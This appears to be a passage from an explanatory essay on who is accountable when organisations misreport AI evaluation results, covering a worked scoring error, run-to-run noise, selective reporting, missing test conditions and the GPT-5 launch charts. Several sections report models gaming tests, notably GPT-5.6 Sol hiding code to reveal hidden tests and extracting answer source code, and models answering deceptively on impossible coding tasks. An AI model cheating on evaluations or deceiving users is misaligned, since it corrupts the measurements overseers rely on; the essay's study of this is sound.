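# Accountability for Flawed Reporting of AI Evaluation Results Within Organisations

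## How a test result becomes a published claim, and what accountability means

Companies that develop AI models run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. The companies report the results to the public in launch posts, charts, press briefings and the system card, a document published with a model that reports its evaluations and safety findings.

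Most people see only the headline figure, the single number or bar that a result becomes known by. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the model released in September 2026, includes several in its first paragraph, such as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Many people make decisions before such a figure appears, and any of those decisions can introduce an error.

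### From the run to the claim

In a hypothetical example, a company is about to release a model that writes software, and it wants a score on a benchmark of 400 tasks, each of which asks the model to repair a faulty program. The benchmark counts a task as passed if the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests, and as failed otherwise, including when time runs out. The strongest rival model has a published score of 79%.

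The research lead first chooses a checkpoint, one of the many saved versions of the model that training produces. Work on the model can continue after testing begins, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests. If the company then releases a later checkpoint, the score is for a model that no customer can use. In the example, the company releases the checkpoint it tested.

An evaluation engineer then sets up the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and limits and often collects the scores. She decides the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts and the time limit (here, thirty minutes a task). These choices can change a score substantially. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness. Both are real results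 for the same model, but comparing either one with a rival's score from the other harness is misleading.

The engineer starts the run. The model finishes 360 of the 400 tasks and runs out of time on the other 40. Machines also crash and connections drop during these runs, so somebody has to read the log to know whether a missing result reflects a weakness of the model or an equipment fault. A grading program written by another engineer applies the hidden tests, and 306 repairs pass. Grading can also go wrong, because a badly written test can reject a correct repair or accept a trick.

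A summary script turns these results into one number. Its author wrote it a year earlier for a different benchmark, where unfinished tasks were nearly always due to equipment faults, so she excluded them from the count. The script therefore divides 306 by 360 and gives 85%. This benchmark's rules include unfinished tasks in the total, so the correct score is 306 divided by 400, or 76.5%.

Even the correct figure has a margin of error. If the 400 tasks are a random sample of tasks of this type, the standard error is the square root of 0.765 × 0.235 ÷ 400, or about 2.1 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 81%. The rival's 79% falls within that interval, so a careful analyst would say that the test does not clearly show which model is better.

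Averaging can also hide how a model performs on specific safety problems. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard format for evaluation reports and tried to fill it in for three models from public documents. For one, OLMo 2, they found safety performance reported only as an average over six datasets, and could not tell how the model did on toxicity, bias or hallucination (false statements presented as fact).

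An analyst on the research team then enters 85% in the results table, beside the rival's 79%. She knows from the log that 40 tasks were excluded, and has calculated that including them would put the model behind its rival. The table has no column for excluded tasks, and she adds no note. The evaluation lead is supposed to check every figure before it leaves the team, but he has thirty benchmarks to check and one afternoon before the launch deadline, and he passes the table on.

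A central team then copies the table into the system card, where a single wrong cell is hard to spot among so much material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics from health questions and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions) to tests by outside bodies, and its section on Preparedness, OpenAI's programme for assessing the most dangerous capabilities, starts on page 71. The details needed to check a score are also not always in one place. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, Dhar and colleagues had to combine developer documentation with a blog post, and still could not establish the metric or the prompting method behind the benchmark scores.

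A designer in the communications department uses the same table to draw the launch chart, with one bar at 85 and another at 79. If the vertical axis starts at 70 instead of zero, the first bar will look two-thirds taller than the second. The chart no longer includes the number of tasks, the time limit or the margin of error.

Finally, the company's president tells journalists that this is the best coding model in the world. Even an accurate score on 400 repair tasks could not support that claim. Statements at real launches can also go far beyond test results. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a closed press briefing with “Welcome to the AGI era”. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable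 work. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, declined to draw that conclusion from its own benchmark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

A figure can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found a hallucination rate of 4.2% in the first copy and 2% in a copy from about three hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of how the available model performs.

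### Who relies on the figure

Customers use published scores to choose a model. In the invented case, a firm that wants to automate software repairs might pay more for the model that scored 85% than for the rival that scored 79%, and assign fewer people to check its output. Investors read the same chart as evidence that the company is ahead of its competitors.

Regulators use evaluations differently, to judge whether a model is safe enough. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model fail, for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Dhar and colleagues argue that public reports on such models should include this evidence. Regulators have little use for a bar chart, but their judgement depends just as much on what the developer left out of the count.

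The company's own managers also rely on the figure, before anyone else does, because they decide whether to release the model. For them a coding score is mostly a commercial matter. But if the 400 tasks had tested whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and the script had dropped 40 cases in which it failed to refuse, the managers might have released a model they would otherwise have held back. Live Science reports that OpenAI did hold a model back over safety concerns, abandoning the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

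### What accountability means

Some weeks after the launch a customer repeats the test, gets 76%, and complains. People inside and outside the company now ask who is accountable.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European government, but *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to AI.

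Each element has a counterpart in the invented case. The forum is the company's board. The actor, which can be a person or an organisation, is the research department, and the head of research speaks for it. She is under an obligation because she would lose her post if she refused the board's summons. She has to explain and justify the department's conduct, including why the script left out 40 tasks, who knew, and why the table went out without a note. Rereading the launch post or reporting the correct score of 76.5% would not be enough. Board members can question her, for example about whether the same script produced any other figures in the system card. They can then judge whether the omission was minor or serious.

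Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if the forum never imposes any, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because a forum may also reward good conduct, and an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still secure redress. For the head of research, the consequences could include an order to correct the chart, bad publicity or the loss of her job.

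This definition excludes several things that are often mistaken for accountability. Publishing a system card provides transparency, which a forum needs, but does not oblige anyone to answer questions. Dhar and colleagues found no structured procedure in their three case studies for outsiders to dispute a published evaluation claim. Control is also broader than accountability, because it includes directing work in advance, as when a manager orders two engineers to check every score. Accountability comes after the fact, although people who expect to face questions may take more care beforehand. Praising a company as "accountable" credits it with a virtue, which Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that either exists or does not.

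The company answers to more than one forum, and each applies different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A court would ask whether the chart broke the law. Other researchers would ask whether the method was sound, and might condemn a chart that the court found lawful.

### Five senses of “responsible”

“Who is responsible for the 85%?” can mean five different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate four senses of responsibility: causing something, holding a role with tasks or duties attached, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. Having to give an account, in Bovens's sense, is a fifth. In the invented case, these five kinds of responsibility fall on four employees and the company, which is a legal person.

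| Sense of “responsible” | Who bears it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Having caused the flaw | The engineer who wrote the summary script | Without her rule on unfinished tasks the figure would have been 76.5% |
| Holding the role that should prevent it | The evaluation lead | Checking the figures is his job |
| Deserving blame | The analyst | She knew what the correct figure was and kept quiet |
| Owing compensation or a penalty | The company | It had promised the customer, by contract, a score of at least 80% |
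| Having to give an account | The head of research | The board can question her, although she joined a month after the launch |

The engineer is one of several causes of the flaw. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The thirty-minute limit, the script, the analyst's silence and the hurried check make up such a set. If any one of them had been absent, the company in the example would not have published 85%. So the person who set the time limit is a cause too, even though the limit was reasonable. Tracing the causes therefore doesn't settle who is to blame. The engineer, for example, wrote a sensible rule for another benchmark and could hardly have foreseen where it would be used.

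The evaluation lead was responsible for the check and did not do it properly. But Porter and colleagues say that for a role to be assigned fairly, the task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other tasks. Checking thirty benchmarks in an afternoon fails at least the third condition, so how much blame he deserves depends partly on whoever gave him so little time.

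A person can give an account without admitting fault. If the head of research satisfies the board that she did nothing wrong, she has still been accountable to it. The term can mislead because Porter and colleagues also use "accountability" for one form of moral responsibility, being open to moral sanction. In Bovens's sense, the analyst, who deserves the blame, may never have to account for anything if no forum asks her to.

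### Four candidates

When a published score turns out to be wrong, there are four obvious places to look for someone, or something, to hold responsible.

One is the presenter, who puts the result before an audience. In the example, this is the president at the press briefing, though the analyst was also a presenter when she gave her table to colleagues. Presenters choose how to word the result, and listeners take that wording on trust.

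Another is the report template. Someone designed its results table without a column for excluded tasks, which made the omission look like normal practice, but someone could change the table.

The software, meaning the harness and the scripts around it, produced the 85% without anyone typing a false number. Porter and colleagues hold that even an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, and cannot be liable. Nguyen and colleagues compare the role of answering to a forum with that of a company director, a status that institutions give to those they expect to justify their conduct and face the consequences. A summary script cannot hold that status, so any question about the software's accountability is about the people who write it, maintain it and approve its use.

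The executives are the remaining candidates. They set the launch date, which determines how much time the evaluation lead has. They also decide how many people check results and what happens to an employee who asks for a delay. Under what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, an outside forum starts with the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and then questions subordinates in private. Individual accountability means judging each person by what they contributed.

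## What counts as misreporting an evaluation

The 85% in the invented case is easy to judge because following the benchmark's own rules gives 76.5%. Most disputes are harder because the published number is often correct, and people object instead to the chart, a missing footnote, the choice of run or the sentence introducing the table.

Misreporting means stating a result in a way that leads a competent reader to believe something the evidence does not support, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. A competent reader knows what a benchmark is and reads the caption and notes beside a chart. They cannot see the logs, and nobody should expect them to search a long system card for a condition that would overturn the headline claim. Because the definition depends on what the reader comes to believe, a literally true statement can still be misreporting. Understating a dangerous model's capabilities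 is misreporting just as much as overstating a coding model's.

### Noise, bad tests and fraud

Two properly conducted runs of the same test rarely give the same score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults, and changed nothing between runs. Each agent combined a model with software that lets it use tools. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent built on the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9%, but its individual runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Scores varied even when the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

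A developer who runs the test once, gets a lucky 26.4% and reports it as the result of one run has not misreported anything. It becomes a problem if the developer presents the lucky run as proof of progress. Bjarnason and colleagues give the example of a rise from 31% to 33%, which could be due to chance alone. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeats their estimate that a developer needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

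A standard formula gives the same numbers. If each model's scores have standard deviation σ and the true difference between the models is d, each model needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d² runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, the formula gives 8.8 runs for a 2-point difference and 35.3 for a 1-point difference.

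A badly built test is a different problem, because a developer can report its score accurately and readers may still learn little about the model. OpenAI concluded in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that scores on that benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. Developers who accurately reported their scores before anyone knew this did not misreport them, but a developer who knows it and still presents the score as a measure of programming skill is misreporting.

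Fraud is narrower than misreporting because it requires someone to know that a statement is false, or not care whether it is true, and to want others to rely on it. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a review of launch announcements from July 2024, Chan regards outright fraud as rare. He found that specific claims about benchmark scores were almost always correct, but headline claims were often misleading. Most misreporting therefore does not involve false numbers.

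### Wrong numbers and wrong pictures

Some reported numbers are wrong, such as the invented 85%, and anyone with the logs and the benchmark's rules can show this. Such errors can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's first published hallucination rate for Astra did so, if its corrected rate is right.

A chart can mislead even when every number on it is right. The shortened axis in the invented launch chart makes a lead of about 8% look like a lead of two-thirds. Bars can also be the wrong height, as in charts that OpenAI showed when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. A careful reader can work out the true values from the printed labels, but people use charts to compare values without reading each one.

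### Missing test conditions

The same model can earn very different scores under different conditions. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average when it had one attempt at each. When it had five attempts at each, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees "52.9%" with no mention of attempts will probably take it for the share of tasks the model solves in one attempt.

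Developers have changed their conditions repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that many people used to compare companies.

| Model | Tasks run | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 500 | No planning tool; extended reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4; average of 5 trials |
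| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 trials |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini onwards | 477 | Average of 4 trials, where OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and submit tool; average of 10 trials |

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page describing the research organisation's own tests, also gives the figures 477 and 489. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, and says such exclusions are fairly common among developers.

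Exclusions of this size can matter because many launch posts report leads of two or three points. Suppose a model would solve 350 of the 500 tasks, or 70%. OpenAI's subset leaves out 23 tasks. If the model would have failed all 23, its score on the subset is 350 ÷ 477, or 73.4%. If it would have solved all 23, its score is 327 ÷ 477, or 68.6%. The real effect is probably smaller than either extreme.

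A developer misreports an evaluation when it puts results from different set-ups side by side as though they were comparable. In one table of SWE-bench scores in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, only the figures for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came from matching conditions. Changing the conditions is not misreporting in itself. An average of 25 trials is a better estimate than an average of 5, and some changes have practical causes. A team might lose some of its planned trials to equipment faults in the week before launch and report the rest rather than wait for a rerun.

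Partial disclosure may not be enough either. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. As Chan points out, GPT-4o got that score with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a question in steps, while the rival scores on the chart came from tests without it. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI mentioned the prompting method in the chart's caption but did not make clear that the other models were tested without it, so a careful reader could still believe the comparison was fair.

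OpenAI handled a similar problem better at the launch of GPT-5. It published results on AIME, a mathematics competition, for models with and without tools, and added a footnote warning readers not to compare the two directly.

### Selection of favourable runs, models and prompts

A developer can also disclose every condition of one run but leave out the other runs. Suppose the model in the invented case has a true average of 76.5%, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is within the range Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The team runs the benchmark five times and publishes only the best score.

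If the runs are independent and normally distributed, the highest of five is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that adds 1.74 points, so the team will publish about 78.2% on average with no change to the model. The published score will also be too high 31 times out of 32, because it falls below the true average only if all five runs do, and each run has a one-in-two chance of doing so.

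More runs make the problem worse, though slowly. The average gain is about 0.8 points for the best of two, 2.3 for the best of ten and 2.9 for the best of twenty-five. Averaging the five runs instead would have given the team an estimate with no upward bias and a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √5, or about 0.7 points.

Companies can select among models as well as runs. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) starts from a report that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. Outsiders usually do not know how many variants a company tried, so the paper calculates how many there could have been before a published lead stopped being convincing. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because identical models add no chances of a lucky score, and the chances grow as the models' errors become less related. In the paper's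 illustrative scenarios, the lead needed to be convincing after testing 27 related variants is the same as after testing 5 to 19 independent ones.

Yang and Chen then audited 394 claims on a public leaderboard that one model had beaten the next. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to pass an ordinary statistical test, even assuming no hidden selection. Hidden selection is therefore a secondary problem on this leaderboard, because noise already undermines nearly every claim. They make no claim about whether any company tested models in secret. On a later version of the leaderboard, they also found a lead that held up under all their main corrections for 27 variants.

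Evaluators can also be selective about how they word the prompt, the instruction given to a model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied six embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. For each of 11 tasks, they generated about 40 reasonable prompts and compared the resulting scores with the published ones. Most of the models had published scores above the median for these prompts. When they gave one model its best prompts and kept the default prompts for its rivals, it rose from fifth place to third.

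Kostiuk and Enevoldsen stress that none of this requires bad intentions. A developer tries several prompts while building a model, keeps the one that works best and reports its score. Some published scores were also well below what a typical prompt would have produced, which no developer would do on purpose. The study covers only small embedding models, so it does not show how large the effect would be for models that write software or answer questions, though keeping what works is normal practice throughout engineering.

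The mistake is to use the same tasks both to choose the best version and to measure its performance. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between which version looked best on the tasks used in the search and how well the chosen version will do on new tasks. Customers want to know how well it will do on new tasks, but a launch post that quotes the winning score shows only how it did in the search. They propose choosing among the versions on one part of the data and measuring performance on another.

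Selection can inflate a score even if the company selects nothing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the "winner's curse" on leaderboards, where among models of equal ability, those near the top tend to have inflated scores because luck helped put them there. A company that ran its model once and came first has done nothing wrong, but its score is still likely to be too high.

### A different model from the one released

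The released model may differ from the checkpoint the developer tested. Meta, for example, advertised a leaderboard score from an unreleased version of Llama 4.

Disclosure can prevent a mismatch between the tested model and the final one from misleading readers. OpenAI stated in its *o3-mini system card* that red teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour) and two persuasion tests had used a near-final checkpoint, and that all other evaluations had used the final model. It said it considered the earlier findings still valid. Readers who disagree with that judgement can tell which results it affects.

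The mismatch can also be in the rival's scores. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 using figures that OpenAI had published in March 2023. By the time of the launch, OpenAI was offering a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Anthropic had acknowledged in a footnote that researchers at Microsoft reported higher figures for GPT-4, perhaps because of better prompts. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that the team had used the newer model and no special prompts.

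Chan nevertheless thought, from using both models, that Claude 3 was probably slightly better. If he was right, Anthropic's chart led readers to a true belief on evidence that did not support it. That is still misreporting, because readers could not know that the belief was true, and the next company to do the same thing may be wrong.

### Conclusions the results do not support

Even if the number, the chart and the test conditions are accurate, the sentence interpreting them may overstate what they show, as with the invented president's "best coding model in the world". Conclusions about safety can also understate what the results show, which may do more harm.

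OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. It divided the work into five stages and compared experts and students who had the model with others who did not. According to Chan, the experts with GPT-4 did better at all five stages and the students at three. OpenAI treated each stage as a separate question and applied a statistical correction for testing several at once, which made the standard of proof for each about five times stricter. By that standard it found no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that OpenAI should have asked only whether the model helped with the task as a whole, and that the combined results for the experts showed that it did. The correction is a respectable way to guard against false alarms, but in a safety test a missed danger can do more harm than a false alarm, and readers can easily take "not significant" to mean "no effect".

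The main developers' safety reports of 2025 often gave scores and a conclusion without explaining how one led to the other. OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group had determined that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the "High" threshold, at which the company requires stronger safeguards, in biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Yet o3 had done well on one of the four biology tests and had matched or beaten human experts on the other three. OpenAI also said its models were close to being able to help novices in a way that would cross the threshold. It did not explain why these scores fell short of the threshold, or what score would have crossed it.

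Other companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind concluded from six multiple-choice tests and some open-ended probing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in biology and related fields, and published no comparison with human performance. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger protections it gave Claude Opus 4, but mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant. For its tests on three simulated computer networks, it reported only that Opus 4 had generally done better than an earlier model, which had already broken into two of the three.

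The tests may also have underestimated the models. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had measured 0.51 for the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic noted that its figures were not directly comparable with METR's, and there may have been a good reason for the difference. But if a low score is used to conclude that a model is safe, readers need to know whether the model was unable to do the tasks or the testers failed to bring out its full ability.

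None of this proves that the models were dangerous. The companies may have had sound reasons that they did not publish, and in biology some details could help an attacker. That risk justifies withholding particular test questions better than it justifies withholding which result would have changed the company's conclusion. Without that information, the published evidence cannot justify the confidence of an unqualified statement that a model is below a threshold.

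Reporting has since become fuller in some respects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) devotes about seven pages to biological and chemical capabilities and six to cybersecurity, though no more than a page to AI self-improvement. OpenAI has also published unflattering findings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in a simulation based on real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 task in 400, far more often than its predecessor. These improvements do not by themselves answer the complaint about the 2025 reports, because a company can add many pages of results and still not explain why they put a model below a threshold.

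### A hard case: three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR published in June 2026 is a hard case for the definition. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

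METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Counting the attempts in which the model cheated as failures may understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

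The best candidate for a single headline figure is 11.3 hours. METR had adopted the rule behind it before this test and had applied it to other models, so nobody could accuse METR of choosing the rule to suit the result. Without a note, however, readers would have wrongly assumed that METR had measured GPT-5.6 Sol about as well as earlier models such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for which it had reported a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and a range of 75 to 350 minutes. They would also have placed Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, though the data could not show whether it belonged there. Adding the interval of 5 to 40 hours would not have fixed this, because the interval was calculated under a single scoring rule, and the choice of rule matters most here.

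So METR could not honestly have reported any single figure on its own. An honest headline would have been that METR could not obtain a reliable measurement because the model cheated too often. METR in effect said this when it stated that it considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of its best rivals, and explained that it based this judgement on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

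If evaluators can withdraw a headline figure whenever they distrust it, a company could claim the same distrust whenever a standard measure gave a disappointing result. That would again be selective reporting. METR avoided this by publishing the figure from its standard rule alongside the other two, so readers could see what it was declining to endorse.

### Whether misreporting requires intent

Many people would resist calling an honest mistake misreporting, because the word sounds like an accusation, and people usually accuse only those who meant to deceive or at least knew what they were doing. Every report also leaves something out, so if innocent omissions count as misreporting, employees may attach too many caveats to each result or keep doubtful results to themselves. Chan, who strongly criticises the companies, concedes that exaggerated claims are not necessarily deliberate, because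 it is difficult to know how well a model performs.

But a flawed report misleads readers whether or not anyone intended it to. In the invented example, the customer who bought the model because of the 85% figure gets the same faulty repairs whether the script's author was dishonest, careless or unlucky. If a manager releases an unsafe model because of a bad figure, the model is equally unsafe in all three cases. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's developer, who reports the prompt that worked best, is sincere. A definition that required intent would miss much of the inflation that selection produces, because the people involved are behaving normally.

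Requiring intent would also delay corrections. Before anyone could call the 85% a misreport, the board would have to establish what the engineer, the analyst, the evaluation lead and the president each knew. With the log and a calculator, the board can establish in an afternoon that the figure is wrong. The definition already limits what a report must include, which addresses the reasonable worry about endless caveats. The analyst needed to mention the 40 excluded tasks, because excluding them changed which model came out ahead, but she did not need to record every crashed machine.

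Intent changes how much blame people deserve. The analyst, who kept quiet about an error she knew of, deserves more blame than the engineer who made it unknowingly. If the analyst had written the faulty rule herself to put the model ahead, the board might reasonably dismiss her. The company's legal position could change too, since fraud depends on what people knew.

The company published the 85% figure, so it has to withdraw that figure once it learns of the error, even if every employee acted in good faith. The president could honestly say he believed the number until the customer complained, but he can no longer say so if he reads the complaint, sees that it is right and leaves the chart up for another month. The correction also has to reach the people who relied on the original figure. If the company quietly changes the number in the launch post, a customer who read the post in its first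 week may go on assigning too few people to check the model's repairs.

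## The responsibility of the person who presents the result

In the invented case, the president who told journalists that his company had the best coding model in the world did not run the test, write the script or draw the chart. There is still a serious argument that he should answer for the 85% figure.

### The argument from assertion

The argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who asserts a figure vouches for it.
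2. The presenter chose to assert this figure.
3. The presenter could have checked it.

The philosopher of language Robert Brandom supports the idea that asserting means vouching. He argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that people who assert something commit themselves to giving reasons for it if challenged, and license others to repeat it on their authority. A journalist who prints "85%" can say she got it from the president. If he then says he never stood behind the number, he is withdrawing the authority he gave her to repeat it.

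Choice matters because people are not usually held responsible for words they were forced to say. The presenter also needs a chance to check the result, since without one they would be blamed for bad luck.

The premises apply fairly well to the president, who could have asked for evidence days earlier or dropped the claim. They apply less well to a product manager in her second year at the company who receives the finished slides an hour before a livestream.

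Whether the product manager vouches for the chart depends on what kind of speaker she is. In *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguishes the person who utters the words, the person who composed them and the party whose position they express. The product manager utters the words, the communications department composed them, and they express the company's position. So the company vouches for the 85% more fully than she does. She still vouches for it more than a newsreader would, because the company put her on stage partly so that her knowledge of the model would make its claims more believable. If she adds "we tested this very carefully", she is also vouching for the result herself. She vouches for less by saying "our evaluation team measured 85%", which also tells listeners whom to ask.

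Her choice is limited. She could ask to drop the slide, but an employee who does that an hour before a launch may suffer for it later. However, she agreed to present, and could have asked then to see the figures a day ahead.

In an hour, the product manager can compare the bars with their labels, which takes a minute or two, and the labels with the results table, which might take ten. Neither check would reveal the error, because the table also contains 85%. She has no time to rerun the test, but she could call the analyst and ask whether the company had left any tasks out of the count. The analyst had volunteered nothing but might have answered a direct question. By this argument, the product manager is answerable for the checks she could have made in the hour, but not for every error in the number.

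### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a livestream. *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a notice on the company's community forum, listed 18 presenters, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The head of the post-training team, which refines models after their initial training, presented the main test results. According to a transcript of the broadcast, *LIVE* (2025), he covered coding, visual reasoning, mathematics, factual accuracy and health in about two and a half minutes. He said that GPT-5 had set a new high on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, but did not read out a score.

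The SWE-bench chart showed GPT-5 scoring 74.9% with extended reasoning and 52.8% without it. Of OpenAI's earlier models, o3 scored 69.1% and GPT-4o scored 30.8%. As the data visualisation site FlowingData pointed out, the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%, which was the same height as the bar for 30.8%. Drawn to scale, o3's bar would have been more than twice as tall as GPT-4o's, and GPT-5's full bar would have been only about 8% taller than o3's.

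About 25 minutes later, another slide compared how often GPT-5 and o3 deceived users. One of its tests, coding deception, gave the models programming tasks they could not complete and measured how often they responded deceptively. GPT-5 was labelled 50.0% and o3 47.4%, yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5%. Since 47.4 is about 2.9 times 16.5, the bars were drawn correctly and GPT-5's label was wrong.

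| Slide | Printed numbers | Bars | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Right | Wrong: o3's far too short | Exaggerated GPT-5's lead |
| Coding deception | Wrong: 50.0% for GPT-5 instead of 16.5% | Right | Made GPT-5 look slightly more deceptive than o3 |

A wish to flatter the new model could explain the error in the coding chart but not the one in the deception chart, where the wrong number hid a real improvement. Viewers could see that the deception slide contradicted itself, but they could not tell from it which part was wrong. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* reported that the slide made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was, which would be true only if the 50.0% had been correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated the day of the launch, shows that the 50.0% was wrong. It gives rates of 0.17 for GPT-5's reasoning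 model and 0.47 for o3.

Altman responded publicly within a day. Landymore's *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* reports that he called the charts "a mega chart screwup from us" on X and joked about GPT-6. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, he said that the company had got the bars wrong on one slide and the numbers wrong on another. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports his explanation that "people were working late and were very tired" and that a lot comes together in the last hours before a livestream. Another employee apologised for an "unintentional chart crime". Tech.co attributes that apology to the person who runs OpenAI's official account, and The Verge attributes it to a member of the marketing staff.

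OpenAI has not said publicly who made the slides, whether anyone checked them, or when the presenters first saw them. Altman said the bar charts went wrong "overnight", so the presenters may have rehearsed with different versions. Landymore noted that OpenAI had not confirmed whether GPT-5 drew the charts, and Altman blamed human error. He did not explain why nobody caught the mistakes before the broadcast.

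Altman said that the launch post and the system card had been right from the start, but Tech.co and Landymore say that OpenAI corrected the charts in the post. PC Gamer found the original video still on OpenAI's YouTube channel with the wrong charts.

The bars drew most of the attention, but the spoken claim of a new high on SWE-bench had a weakness that viewers could not have seen on the chart. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 tasks, only 0.4 points above the 74.5% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored on the full 500. On the full set, GPT-5 would have scored about 71% if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks and about 76% if it had solved them all. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) lists the omitted tasks and says that they did not run reliably on its equipment. This is plausible, and nothing suggests that OpenAI left them out to raise its score. But the evidence did not clearly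 establish a new high, and the presenter could have known that only if he had asked about the omitted tasks or been told about them.

### The charts on the eve of the Challenger launch

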